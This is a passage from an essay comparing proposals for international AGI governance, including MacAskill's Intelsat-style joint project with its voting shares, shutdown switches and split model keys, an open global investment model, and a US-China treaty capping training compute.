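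The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would own 52 percent of the project, and the other eight would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that had neither attacked a member nor trained very large models without permission. The remaining 23 percent would be for sale to other countries and to companies, but companies would get no votes.

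The United States could decide ordinary questions alone. Major ones, such as when to release a model and what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. But if companies bought the whole 23 percent, countries would hold only 77 percent of the shares, and the American 52 percent would amount to 67.5 percent of the votes, enough to meet the two-thirds vote requirement alone. Only the need for six of the nine founders to agree would then restrain the United States. The draft treaty attached to the plan leaves out the founders' agreement, probably by oversight.

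The project would ask for the consent of a few rich democracies, most of them close American allies. MacAskill admits that this is unjust to most of the world's people, but he thinks nothing broader may be feasible. Other countries could accept the limits on training in return for cheap access to AI, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Many would probably acquiesce, and members would shut those that refused out of trade in AI.

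China could join, but not as a founder. To join, it would have to stop training its most advanced models and rely on a promise from the country it has most reason to fear. Patell and Guest think it is hard to make that promise credible, and if the Chinese government didn't believe it, China would do better to keep its own programme. MacAskill would also leave Taiwan out of the founding group, even though it makes most of the advanced chips, because he thinks this would make China more likely to join.

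Some founders have leverage because they could withhold chipmaking machines or memory, but that leverage would fall once the United States owned enough chips to build AGI. The draft treaty requires members to agree on permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. This promise to renegotiate could help the strongest member, which might be far stronger by then, whereas in 1964 such a promise was a concession to the weaker side.

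### What would stop the leader from leaving

Members could leave Intelsat easily. Article XVI of the permanent treaty, which the Japanese space agency JAXA reproduces, let a member withdraw on three months' notice. The member lost its votes at once and owed only its share of earlier commitments. Taiwan's government left this way in 1976.

MacAskill's plan relies on physical obstacles instead. Half the project's computing power would be outside the United States. All the founders would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres. Each model would be encrypted and divided among the founders, and two-thirds of them would have to agree to unlock it.

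These measures would make a sudden American takeover harder, and the chips abroad would add a potential loss, though one the United States could reduce. But the other half of the chips would be on American soil, where the government could try to disable the switches before anyone used them. A model also has to be unlocked somewhere for people to use it, which gives a thief a chance to copy it. The American engineers who built the model would still know how to build another. The 2025 report leaves open whether members could enforce their agreement against a member that had gained a decisive strategic advantage.

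*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes a looser arrangement, in which people and governments around the world buy shares in AI companies. It claims this would be more practical than an organization like Intelsat if AGI is close, because the companies already exist. Foreign shareholders would get some of the profits, but they would depend on the host government to respect their property. In November 1979, during the hostage crisis in Tehran, President Carter froze about $12 billion of Iranian assets. The proposal includes measures to reduce this risk, but a government that broke its promise not to dominate other countries might also break its promises to their investors.

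A more drastic solution is for nobody to build the most powerful systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs using more than about a quarter of the computing that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used for its R1 model. Each side would help track the world's AI chips and could check the other's compliance. A state that left would have to restart its research from roughly the same place as its rival, so it would not dominate at once. The penalty for leaving could therefore be much smaller.

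Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up the American lead and that the political will for it doesn't yet exist. Whether a leader would sign depends partly on how sure it is of winning. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to it, losing is worth −100, and a treaty that stops the race is worth 20. If its probability of winning is w, racing is worth 200w − 100, so the leader prefers the treaty when w is below 0.6. When w is 0.9, racing is worth 80, and the leader would want much better terms before giving up its lead.
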